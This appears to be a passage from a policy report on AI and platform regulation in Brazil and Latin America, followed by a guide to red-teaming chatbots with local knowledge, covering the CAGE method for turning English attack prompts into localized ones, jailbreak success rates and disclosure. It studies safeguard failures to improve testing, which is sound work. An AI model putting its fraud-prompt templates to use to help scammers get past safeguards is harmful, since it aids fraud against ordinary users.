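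Enforcement has started gently. On the day it issued the chatbot rules, the government also restructured ANPD and provided for a national center to process reports, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *ECA Digital em prática* (2026). Brownpipe's *Nova agenda regulatória da ANPD para 2026-2027*, a blog post by a privacy company, reports that ANPD planned to begin with guidance on difficult subjects such as age checks and leave sanctions for later. A new regulator has good reasons to start this way, but it means the first half-yearly reports will probably arrive before anyone has tested the fines.

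### Synthetic media in elections

The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes and enforces Brazil's detailed election rules. For the 2024 local elections, it banned deepfakes and required labels on other AI content in campaigns. A resolution of 2 March 2026 added a blackout around each vote, as O Popular's *Eleições 2026 terão novas regras para uso de inteligência artificial* (2026) reported. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody could publish or promote new AI content with the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even with a label.

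The TSE rules require platforms to immediately remove content that breaks these limits, on their own initiative or on a court's order. Platforms that sell political promotion must also give advertisers a field for declaring AI use. Politicians risk more than a fine, because the TSE (2026) treats AI content that violates the rules as misuse of the media and, in some circumstances, as abuse of power, which can strip a winner of the office and bar a candidate from running for eight years.

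The courts apply these rules. In a case from the 2024 mayoral race in Fortaleza, the TSE ruled that a fine was justified for a candidate who had posted a TikTok video with an altered image and voice. In August 2026, the TSE supported urgent measures against a realistic AI video that had no label. The court reasoned that the law protects political criticism, but that the missing label made the case a question of transparency. But compliance was poor, since more than half of the AI items in Lupa's count had no label.

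ARTIGO 19 (2026) credits the court with accepting suggestions from a public consultation, but also found ambiguous passages and gaps that judges would have to resolve. These rules have an advantage over the others on language because Brazilian judges, who know the politicians and the jokes, decide the disputed cases. The judges bring some local knowledge even if the platform has none, but only after the video has spread and somebody has complained.

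### The AI bill

Brazil's Senate passed PL 2338, a general AI bill, in December 2024, but it is not yet law. The Senate's version sorts AI systems by risk, requires impact assessments for high-risk uses and sets fines of up to 50 million reais per violation. Its main duties do not include testing systems in Portuguese, although an impact assessment would be a natural place to do so.

The bill has since been in the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, declined to hold a vote that week and said a vote would depend on agreement with the Senate (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). In July, Congress postponed the vote until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October, deputies were still discussing the bill along with 37 attached proposals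 (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

The presidential runoff on 25 October left less than two months before the summer recess. If the deputies change the text, it has to return to the Senate, and companies would then get time to adapt. The bill is therefore unlikely to change how anyone tests a chatbot before 2027, and any change will probably come later than that.

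### Peru, Chile, Colombia and Mexico

Peru passed an AI law in 2023, before any of its larger neighbors, and issued the implementing regulation in September 2025. The regulation took effect in January 2026. It prohibits some uses of AI, such as manipulating people's decisions, and requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk ones, such as hiring, credit and health care. Private companies have one to four years to comply, depending on their sector.

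The regulation has no scale of fines of its own, so penalties depend on other laws, such as data protection and consumer rights laws. It is also poorly suited to addressing misuse, because a chatbot that a fraudster gets to write a fake bank message is not a high-risk system in the same sense as software that rejects loan applications. Peru has a separate law that gives speakers of Quechua and other Indigenous languages the right to use them with public bodies, but it places no duty on foreign chatbot providers.

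Chile's government introduced a risk-based AI bill in May 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies sent it to the Senate in 2025. As introduced, the bill allowed fines of up to about $1.5 million. Chile's new data protection agency would enforce it, but the agency was not due to start work until December 2026.

Colombia's government presented a similar bill in July 2025. Many earlier AI bills there expired because a bill lapses if it doesn't get through its first debate by the end of the yearly session in June. Mexican legislators have filed dozens of proposals. Several would first amend the constitution to give Congress clear authority to pass a general AI law.

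Mexico also has less freedom than Brazil to make platforms liable. Its trade agreement with the United States and Canada limits laws that treat a platform as the author of what its users post, though it makes an exception for criminal law. If a Mexican court copied the Brazilian ruling, that could lead to a trade dispute.

Legislators have found it easier to punish the people who misuse AI. In 2025, Peru made the use of AI an aggravating factor in several crimes, and Colombia did the same for impersonation. These laws might deter local fraudsters if the police can find them, but they give OpenAI or Meta no reason to improve their safeguards.

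### What the rules require on language

The EU's Digital Services Act is a useful comparison because it names languages. The table covers the same three questions for each set of rules.

| Rules | Testing in the local language | Moderators who know the local variety | Disclosure of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court ruling and platform decree (Brazil) | Implied at most | Implied at most | No, but ANPD can ask for data |
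| Decree on intimate images (Brazil) | Implied for AI services | No | No |
| ECA Digital (Brazil) | Implied by risk assessments | No | Not specifically, though reports must be in Portuguese |
| Electoral rules (Brazil) | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | Only AI labels and declarations |
| PL 2338 (Brazil, bill) | Not a main duty | No | Not a main duty |
| AI regulation (Peru) | Not a main duty | No | Not a main duty |
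| Digital Services Act (EU) | No | No | Moderators and accuracy, by official EU language |

Even the EU doesn't require platforms to hire a minimum number of Portuguese-speaking moderators. Its Digital Services Act only requires very large platforms to publish how many they have, describe moderators' language skills and training, and report how accurate their automated systems are in each language. The published figures showed how tiny X's Spanish and Portuguese teams were, but the requirement did not stop X from shrinking them further. The European Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification marks, a poor advertising archive and researchers' lack of access to data, not for moderator staffing.

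Copying the EU duty word for word would achieve little in Latin America. A Brazilian report that listed moderators by language would show a large number for Portuguese, but not whether they are based in Lisbon or Recife. Brazil would learn more by requiring platforms to report the country where moderators work, error rates on Brazilian posts and the time taken to remove those posts. ECA Digital already requires reports every six months, so ANPD could try to add these figures through its own rules, at least for content that affects children.

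None of these disclosure duties would reveal much about chatbot refusals. The EU's moderator figures concern platforms, and the Latin American rules allow a company to publish one safety score for seven languages, as Anthropic does.

### The dispute over liability and speech

Supporters of the Brazilian rules argue that foreign companies neglect the country because doing so costs them nothing. In *A internet não foi pensada para crianças e adolescentes. Até agora* (2026), Instituto Alana, a children's rights organization that backs ECA Digital, welcomes the shift to products that are safe by default. The case is strongest for advertising. If Meta had to compensate victims of the scam ads it let through, it would make commercial sense for the company to lower its 95% threshold for banning advertisers and improve its fraud detection in Portuguese.

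Critics reply that a company can also avoid liability by removing too much. Suppose that a post has a probability p of being unlawful, that leaving an unlawful post up costs the company L, and that removing a lawful one costs it R. The company saves money by removing the post whenever

p > R / (L + R)

If leaving up an unlawful post costs a company 99 times as much as removing a lawful one, the company will remove anything with more than a 1% chance of being unlawful. Toffoli's text makes the cost of wrongful removal small for the listed serious crimes, because a company owes no compensation even when a court orders it to restore the post. A filter that understands Portuguese poorly makes this worse because it is unsure about more posts, so it removes more harmless slang.

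The final ruling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A company that reviews a reported post carefully and finds reasonable doubt can leave it up, which lowers L for posts that are hard to judge. The platform decree also protects satire, criticism and religious expression. But a careful review requires a person who understands the post, so deleting it is still quicker. Whether companies hire reviewers or delete posts will depend on how courts interpret "reasonable doubt". The rules are too recent for anyone to know how courts will interpret it.

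Another objection is that the decree lets the attorney general's office, which represents the federal government, demand the removal of deceptive ads about public policies. This would help against fake ads for Brazilian benefits. It could also tempt a government to go after misleading but legitimate criticism, especially because the decree treats any ad that isn't clearly labeled or recognizable as an ad as deceptive. To limit abuse, the decree forbids the regulator from demanding the removal of individual criminal or unlawful posts. NIC.br (2025), which manages Brazil's internet domain names, asked the Supreme Court to clarify which services the ruling covered, because some passages referred to all internet applications and others only to social networks.

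Brazil has shown that it can force a large foreign platform to obey court orders. In August 2024, Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended X nationwide after it defied orders to block accounts and closed its Brazilian office. By October, X had appointed a legal representative, blocked the accounts and paid 28.6 million reais in fines. But a platform can obey particular orders and still moderate poorly day to day, and a suspension harms millions of users, as the appeals judge in the Telegram case pointed out. Threats are even less effective against an undressing app with no office or income in Brazil. A court can order internet providers to block the app, but its makers can relaunch it under another name.

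The US government has taken the companies' side. In July 2025, President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro and what he called secret and unlawful censorship orders to American platforms. His administration also opened a trade investigation that covered Brazil's digital rules and Pix, and imposed sanctions on Moraes. The complaint about censorship has some merit because a few of the Brazilian orders targeted people living in the United States, where their posts were legal. But the tariff also put pressure on the court that was trying Bolsonaro, a Trump ally.

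The United States later exempted coffee, beef and other foods from the tariff, and it lifted the sanctions on Moraes in December 2025. Brazil kept its rules. The government issued its two platform decrees in May 2026, and the Supreme Court confirmed the core of its ruling a month later.

A smaller country might not have held out. Brazil is also home to the great majority of the world's Portuguese speakers, so a company that improves its safeguards to satisfy Brazilian regulators improves them for most speakers of the language. No Spanish-speaking country has that advantage. If Honduras passed the same laws, a company could more easily pay the fine, ignore it or leave.

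## How is red-teaming with local knowledge done, and who could do it?

In red-teaming with local knowledge, people who know a country's frauds, slang and institutions try to make a model fail in that country's context, systematically enough to compare failure rates. A team of native speakers could probably run a sound test for one country for $10,000 to $25,000. *LatAm-RT* is a small published set of localized prompts in Latin American Spanish, but the most extensive test results for the region still concern hate speech in Brazil. Most people in the region who could do this work are volunteers or depend on short grants, and a Brazilian institute that could do it permanently is still a proposal.

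### What existing benchmarks leave out

Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks and scored each one from 0 to 2 on up to nine qualities. The table shows the averages for the 27 that test safety and leaves out the ten that test general abilities.

| Quality | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Results reported by language | 1.44 |
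| Scarcity of data acknowledged | 1.33 |
| Data written by native speakers | 1.07 |
| Cultural adaptation | 0.96 |
| Over-refusal measured | 0.93 |
| Harm categories based on local experience | 0.81 |
| Community involvement | 0.78 |
| Usefulness for real products | 0.78 |
| Dialects and mixed languages | 0.44 |

Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks use only the standard written form of each language. That can make a model look safer than it is. In an Indonesian benchmark, models that did well on formal prompts gave unsafe answers much more often to prompts in colloquial Indonesian and in local languages. A test in standard Spanish could be just as misleading about how a model responds to Chilean slang.

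Mustafa and Wu recommend writing at least some of the data in the target language, basing harm categories on local experience, and including dialects and mixed languages. They also want testers to report results by language, measure over-refusal, and imitate the conditions of real products. The advice is sensible, but nobody has shown that benchmarks built this way lead to safer products. The ratings of the benchmarks are also rough. When a second rater rescored a third of them, the two raters agreed exactly only 51% of the time, though they were within one point 92% of the time.

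None of the 27 safety benchmarks focuses on Latin America, but four of the ten ability benchmarks cover the region's languages. The review describes the field as of late 2025, so it omits MiJaBench, the Brazilian collection of jailbreaks.

### Choosing harms, countries and testers

A team should start from local evidence rather than an English list of harms. In Brazil, it could use scam ads collected by NetLab, complaints to SaferNet's hotline, Lupa's election tracker and court decisions. In countries with fewer published records, it would have to interview bank fraud staff, consumer agencies and journalists. The team should then favor harms that are common, serious and easier to cause with a chatbot's help. Fake Pix notices meet all three criteria. Undressing apps do severe damage, but the team couldn't assess them by typing requests to chatbots.

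Few budgets would cover twenty countries, so the team would usually have to choose among them. Brazil and Mexico have the most users, Argentina or Chile would add a very different vocabulary, and Paraguay or Guatemala would bring in people who mix Spanish with an Indigenous language. The team should set quotas for each country before recruiting. AraSafe, an Arabic benchmark in the review, collected 12,000 prompts from 110 native speakers in eight countries, but about two thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. A Spanish test that recruited online without quotas could easily end up with mostly Mexican contributors.

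Testing works best when it combines different kinds of experience. A fraud investigator knows what a convincing notice looks like, a fact-checker knows which rumors are circulating, and a security researcher knows how to build a jailbreak. Few people know all three, so testers should work in pairs or small groups.

Testers also need protection. Sending hundreds of harmful requests can get an account banned and may break the provider's terms, so the team should ask for written permission or a research account before it starts. It should also get legal advice, because the law may restrict keeping or sharing some of the material, and it should never ask a model to produce sexual images of children. Short shifts, counselling and the right to refuse a topic reduce the strain of reading hate speech. Members of a targeted group are often the best judges of an insult, but they should not have to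 read hundreds of insults about themselves. Anyone writing prompts about cartels or neo-Nazi cells should stay anonymous in publications and have no contact with real members.

### Writing matched prompts

To find out why a model fails, the team needs to vary language and local setting separately. Here are four versions of one fraud, with invented failure rates.

| | American setting | Brazilian setting |
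|---|---|---|
| In English | Fake tax refund from the IRS: 4% | Fake central bank notice: 8% |
| In Portuguese | Fake tax refund from the IRS: 5% | Fake central bank notice: 12% |

Switching to Portuguese adds 1 point in the American setting and 4 in the Brazilian one, an average of 2.5. Switching to the Brazilian setting adds 4 points in English and 7 in Portuguese, an average of 5.5. In this example, the main problem is the model's lack of knowledge about the fraud, and more Portuguese translations of American examples would do little to fix it. A test that compared only the American version in English with the Brazilian version in Portuguese would show an increase of 8 points, but not whether language or setting caused most of it.

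The versions must be equally detailed. If the Brazilian notice names the service, the fee and the deadline, the American one should too. Human translators should prepare or at least check the translations, because a chatbot may refuse to translate a harmful request or soften it without saying so. Mustafa and Wu describe a Chinese and English benchmark whose developers found that ChatGPT did both and switched to another translation system.

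Each group of harmful prompts also needs harmless ones that resemble it. For the Pix fraud, these could include a bank's warning to customers, a journalist's question about how the scam works and a shopkeeper's payment reminder. The harmless prompts should also include slang and mixed languages. One type of filter in the review flags text that is statistically unusual according to a model. It wrongly blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9% of those that mixed languages, so a test with only harmful prompts would have overstated how well it works.

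### How CAGE produces local prompts

Writing every prompt from scratch is slow, and the results are hard to compare between countries. *CAGE*, the framework behind the Asian comparison of translated and localized prompts, instead adapts existing attacks in three stages, keeping their structure and replacing their cultural content.

The first stage collects English prompts from six safety datasets and sorts them into 12 categories and 53 narrower types of harm. If a dataset doesn't label the narrower type, six language models each suggest one. The framework keeps the prompt only if all six agree, and people check the final labels.

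Next, a model rewrites each prompt to include every element its category requires, then replaces the specifics with labelled blanks. A request about illegal activity must have an act and a target, and may also have a method and a context. For the Recife fraud, the act is impersonating a public body and the target is people who hope to recover money. The method is charging a small fee through Pix, and the context is the real service for forgotten money. The finished prompts can still vary in wording because the blanks only fix what each prompt must contain.

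Finally, a model fills the blanks with local material and writes the prompt in the target language. For harms with a clear legal definition, the material comes from laws and court decisions. For hate speech and other subjects that change quickly, it comes from popular topics on news sites and online forums. People check that the material is relevant before the model uses it.

The researchers built a Korean test this way and compared it with three simpler methods, using 1,200 prompts for each. Across four open-weight models, direct requests succeeded on average 17% of the time when translated literally, 18% when local names filled fixed sentences, 20% when GPT-4.1 adapted them from its own knowledge, and 28% with CAGE. A team in Bogotá that asked a chatbot to "make these Colombian" might therefore miss most of the extra failures that CAGE would find. But a higher success rate doesn't prove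 that a test is more realistic, and a language model did most of the rating of the prompts' quality.

CAGE's researchers also checked whether the extra detail in localized prompts, rather than the local setting, makes them more effective. They wrote 600 prompts of each of four kinds and sent them as direct requests. These are the percentages of harmful answers:

| Model | General, English | Detailed, English and American | General, Korean | Detailed, Korean |
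|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.7 | 8.6 | 32.4 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.5 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 20.1 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 13.6 | 21.9 | 18.1 | 23.1 |

Detail made Llama safer in English and less safe in Korean, which suggests that it recognized the American specifics as signs of harm but not the Korean ones. The researchers conclude that detail alone can't explain the results and that missing cultural knowledge is the main cause. The Llama results support this conclusion, but the evidence from Gemma is weaker, because detail raised its failures in both languages, by 3 points in English and 10 in Korean. For EXAONE, a Korean company's model, detail raised failures by 8 points in English and 5 in Korean.

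The experiment also changed language and setting together, so it can't show how much of the increase comes from the Korean language. Measuring that would require Korean frauds described in English, like the version in the top right of the Brazilian example.

CAGE's researchers also built a test for Khmer, but CAGE should be easier to apply in Spanish and Portuguese because court records and news are plentiful in those languages. Its relevance check covers only the collected material, so native speakers should also read every finished prompt.

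### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a model fails on 4% of direct requests in English, and the team wants to know whether it fails on 8% in Mexican Spanish. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For two independent sets of prompts, the number needed in each language is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

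where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Here that is 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0736) / 0.0016, or about 550 prompts per language.

Many tests have only a few hundred prompts, split into smaller groups. The table shows the effect of this on a set of 300 prompts per language.

| How the team divides 300 prompts | Prompts per group | Smallest rise from 4% it would usually detect |
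|---|---|---|
| No division | 300 | To about 10% |
| Four countries | 75 | To about 18% |
| Four countries and four harms | About 19 | To about 40% |

With 19 prompts per group, the test would probably miss a failure rate for fraud in Chile that was five times the English rate. If the 16 comparisons are independent and each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is also high, at 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Reliable results for all 16 groups would take 8,800 prompts in Spanish alone. A smaller team should choose one main comparison in advance, such as all harms in Mexico, and treat the rest as clues for later tests.

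Testing the same requests in both languages can reduce the number of prompts needed, because only requests with different results affect the comparison. If every request that fails in English also fails in Spanish, about 200 pairs are enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 4% in English to 8% in Spanish. If the results in the two languages are unrelated, the team still needs about 550 pairs. The real number will be somewhere in between, so planning for 550 is safe.

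Rewording a scenario adds less information than writing a new one. Suppose a team writes five prompts for each of 60 scenarios, and the results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3. The 300 prompts give about as much information as 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 136, independent prompts. Sending each prompt ten times gives a better estimate of how the model responds to that prompt, but it doesn't test any new frauds.

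Jailbreak tests can be smaller because failure rates and the differences between languages are usually larger. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 20% to 35% takes about 135 prompts per language. A team with little money could therefore learn more from a jailbreak test, although a direct request is closer to what an ordinary fraudster would try.

### Labelling answers and reporting failures

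Two native speakers from the country being tested should label a sample of the answers without seeing each other's labels, and a third should settle disagreements. The labelers need written rules for difficult cases, such as an answer that refuses but then gives practical tips. An LLM judge can label the rest if the team measures the judge's errors separately in each language.

Those errors can be corrected. If the judge catches a share s of harmful answers and correctly passes a share c of safe ones, then

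true failure rate = (reported rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

The judge in the earlier example missed 6 of 18 harmful answers in Portuguese, so it caught about two-thirds of them (s = 0.67). Assuming no false alarms (c = 1), the formula corrects the reported failure rate from 6% to 9%. False alarms matter even more when failures are rare. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe answers would add nearly two percentage points to a true failure rate of 4%. People should therefore read every answer the judge flags, plus a random sample of those it passes.

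Before publishing, the team should send the company the failed prompts, the answers and the exact model version. Security researchers often give companies about 90 days to fix a software flaw, and a similar deadline would work here. The company may train the model on the reported prompts without fixing its responses to similar ones, so the team should keep half its prompts secret for the retest.

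The published report should give failure rates and over-refusal by country and language, with margins of error, because a single average would hide the differences between them. One filter cited in the review had an F1 score of 79% on Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, but 2% on Tamil, which is also spoken there.

### Who could run the tests

Most of the cost is people's time. If writing a localized prompt and its matched versions takes 30 minutes and a second native speaker spends 10 minutes checking them, 550 prompts would take about 370 hours. Having two people each label 1,000 answers, at three minutes per answer, would add 100 hours. Mustafa and Wu report that one large multilingual project paid its professional translators between $19 and $54 an hour. At those rates, the work would cost about $9,000 to $25,000, not counting coordination, legal advice, counselling and fees for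 using the models.

| Who runs the test | Cost | Access to models | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company | Small for a large developer | Full, including filters and unreleased models | Low | Weeks |
| A university | Tens of thousands of dollars | Usually public models | High, unless companies pay for it | Months |
| A public event | Low per person | Models the organizers can obtain | Depends on the sponsors | A weekend, after months of preparation |
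| A civil-society panel | Mostly wages | Usually public models | High, but often reliant on donors | Weeks, once trained |
| A government institute | Millions of dollars a year | Sometimes unreleased models, by agreement | High from companies, lower from the government | Years to set up, then weeks |

AI companies could run the most useful tests soonest. They can switch off a filter to see whether it causes the gap in safeguards, and they can fix problems before release. But they also decide what to publish, and some current system cards disclose very little. A university's results are more credible, but they often apply to a model that the company has already replaced.

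Civil-society groups usually know the harms best. Staff at fact-checking agencies and victim hotlines see new frauds long before they appear in a benchmark, but few of these groups have people who can run thousands of prompts and analyze the results. It would probably be most practical for a university team to run the test, for these groups to choose the harms, and for native speakers in each country to write the prompts. Companies could contribute free access to their models as long as they had no say over publication.

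A government institute can negotiate for access that universities rarely get. It would also give the country a say in international projects like the January 2026 joint test of ten languages, which included neither Spanish nor Portuguese.

### Public exercises in Singapore and Latin America

Singapore's government has run the best-known multilingual exercise. According to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), most red-teaming had a Western focus, so Singapore's media development authority, IMDA, held the event in November 2024 with Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit that organizes AI tests. People from nine Asian countries looked for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages. This year's round instead tested whether AI applications leak private data, and had more than 80 participants from 14 countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*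 (2026).

That is about six people per country, so one persistent tester could noticeably change a country's failure rate. Events like this are better for finding types of failure than for measuring how common they are. A sensible follow-up would turn the failures found into a fixed set of prompts and test them as described above.

No Latin American government seems to have held a comparable exercise. The closest event was a research hackathon that the nonprofit Apart Research organized with local groups in June 2026. Teams had a weekend to write a short report on AI safety, security or governance. Seven of the 17 in-person hubs were in Latin America, and the rest were in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The Latin American hubs produced 45 of the 216 submissions.

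Several of the Mexican projects looked at local language, including "Slang Bypass", about safeguard failures in Mexican regional Spanish, and "DialectSafe", about speech recognition (AI Safety México, Montalvo and colleagues, 2026, *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*). The hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara attracted 65 people, three of them online, and cost about $35 per person because universities and the state of Jalisco provided free venues. None of the participants had published AI safety research before. Many expected to build a product, and mentors had to steer them toward research questions.

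The hackathon shows that people are interested and that direct costs are low, but it doesn't show how well safeguards work in Mexico. Three people could hardly write, check and label 550 matched prompts in a weekend, but they could write 50 good ones. If the 19 Mexican teams had all followed the same plan, together they could have written more than enough for one country.

The hub in Bogotá cost about $104 per person, excluding the organizer's unpaid time. It had 179 applicants, and its teams won two of the six main prizes. Its organizer, a political scientist with a full-time job, concluded that the main constraint was organizers' time, not talent or money for the event, and that time was especially limiting afterwards, when participants wanted to continue.

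### Organizations in the region

The Advanced Knowledge Center for Immersive Technologies (AKCIT), at the Federal University of Goiás, produced MiJaBench and is the best prepared to run a large test in Portuguese, though AI safety is only part of its work. Its next test could add the direct requests, frauds and harmless prompts that MiJaBench lacks. Partners in Mexico or Colombia could extend the test to Spanish.

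The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub has a couple of hundred members and is probably the region's largest AI safety community. It works with the University of Buenos Aires and offers courses, workshops and a six-month scholarship with mentoring and a stipend. Its members have published on monitoring models' reasoning and on preventing models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, rather than on local fraud. They have the technical skills to test safeguards, but much of their research comes from hackathons and lacks the steady funding that a yearly test would need.

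LANAIS, the Latin American Network for AI Safety, launched in June 2025 to connect such groups. It planned a public directory of researchers and organizations, career guides and occasional events. It doesn't appear to run tests, but the directory could help a team in Brazil find native speakers in Honduras or Chile.

Foreign donors pay for most of this community's work. Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given roughly $800,000 in a handful of grants to build up AI safety work in the region. The same amount would pay for about thirty country tests at $25,000 each. But depending on one or two foreign funders makes the groups fragile. Condor Camp in Brazil and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, once the region's two best-known training programs, have both closed. Some local institutions also hesitate to join projects if they suspect the agenda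 was set abroad.

A permanent institute could solve the funding problem. In 2025, CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank on international relations, and ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, proposed an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil. It would do research, write technical guidelines and cooperate with similar institutes abroad, but it would not regulate companies. Experts from several sectors would govern it so that neither the government nor industry could take control. After discussions with more than 25 Brazilian participants, two thirds of them from government, the two organizations identified public, private and mixed funding as options.

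In mid-2026 the institute was still only a proposal, with no budget. Microsoft paid for part of the proposal, which doesn't make the design wrong but shows how hard it will be for the institute to stay independent. If it relied on private money, it could end up testing its own sponsors' models. The proposal also emphasizes opportunities as much as safety and includes little about testing in Portuguese, so even if Brazil created the institute, someone would still have to put local fraud on its agenda.

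The proposal's table of existing institutes gives an idea of the cost. As of October 2024, Singapore's had about $7.5 million a year and the UK's more than $65 million. The Brazilian government's AI plan for 2024 to 2028 sets aside 40 million reais (about $8 million), all from a national science fund, for a National Center for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI. That averages about $1.6 million a year, far less than Singapore spends, but it could easily cover regular tests in Portuguese if the center chose to do them.

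The data protection agency, ANPD, may start sooner. *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* (Lobato, 2026) reports that the agency's innovation laboratory is setting up an AI center to provide the infrastructure and trained staff to analyze AI systems. ANPD already enforces the rules on chatbots that children use and on intimate images, so it has a reason to test whether safeguards recognize Brazilian slang. Companies might share less with a regulator that can fine them than with an advisory institute, but the regulator's results would be harder to ignore.

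No other Latin American government runs an AI safety institute, and as of mid-2026 none from the region belonged to the international network of such institutes.

### Do published tests help attackers?

Publishing a set of effective attacks could help fraudsters, depending on what the set contains. A plain request for a fake Pix notice teaches a Brazilian fraudster nothing, since he knows the fraud better than the researchers do. A jailbreak that works on many models is more useful to him, and so is a list showing which model fails most often in Portuguese. The risk lasts longest with open-weight models because old copies stay in use.

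CAGE limited the risk by reviewing each request for its Korean prompts and allowing their use only for safety research. It published the scripts that judge answers but withheld the code that generates attacks. Withholding the code protects the most reusable part from misuse but makes the work harder to check or extend. Researchers in Honduras may also find it harder to get approval for the prompts than those at a famous university. A Latin American team could publish its totals and harmless prompts, share direct harmful requests with approved researchers, and give working jailbreaks only to the companies concerned.

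Keeping red-teaming results secret can do more harm than it seems to. If nobody publishes results for Portuguese, buyers can't compare products and companies have little reason to improve, while fraudsters can still find weaknesses by trial and error. Publishing failure rates without the attacks gives buyers most of the benefit and reveals little that helps an attacker.

Tests also become less useful over time. Companies replace models within months, and frauds change with the news, so prompts about the Pix tax rumor of January 2025 would already look dated. Developers may train on published prompts, deliberately or not, so that a model does well on the test without becoming safer.

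CAGE separates structure from content, so the template for impersonating a public body can stay the same while native speakers replace the service, the bait and the slang each year. But if every prompt changes, nobody can tell whether a lower failure rate means a safer model or an easier test. The team could keep 300 of its 550 prompts fixed and private to measure change over time, and write 250 new ones each year. At the assumed 40 minutes per prompt, this would take about 170 hours a year.
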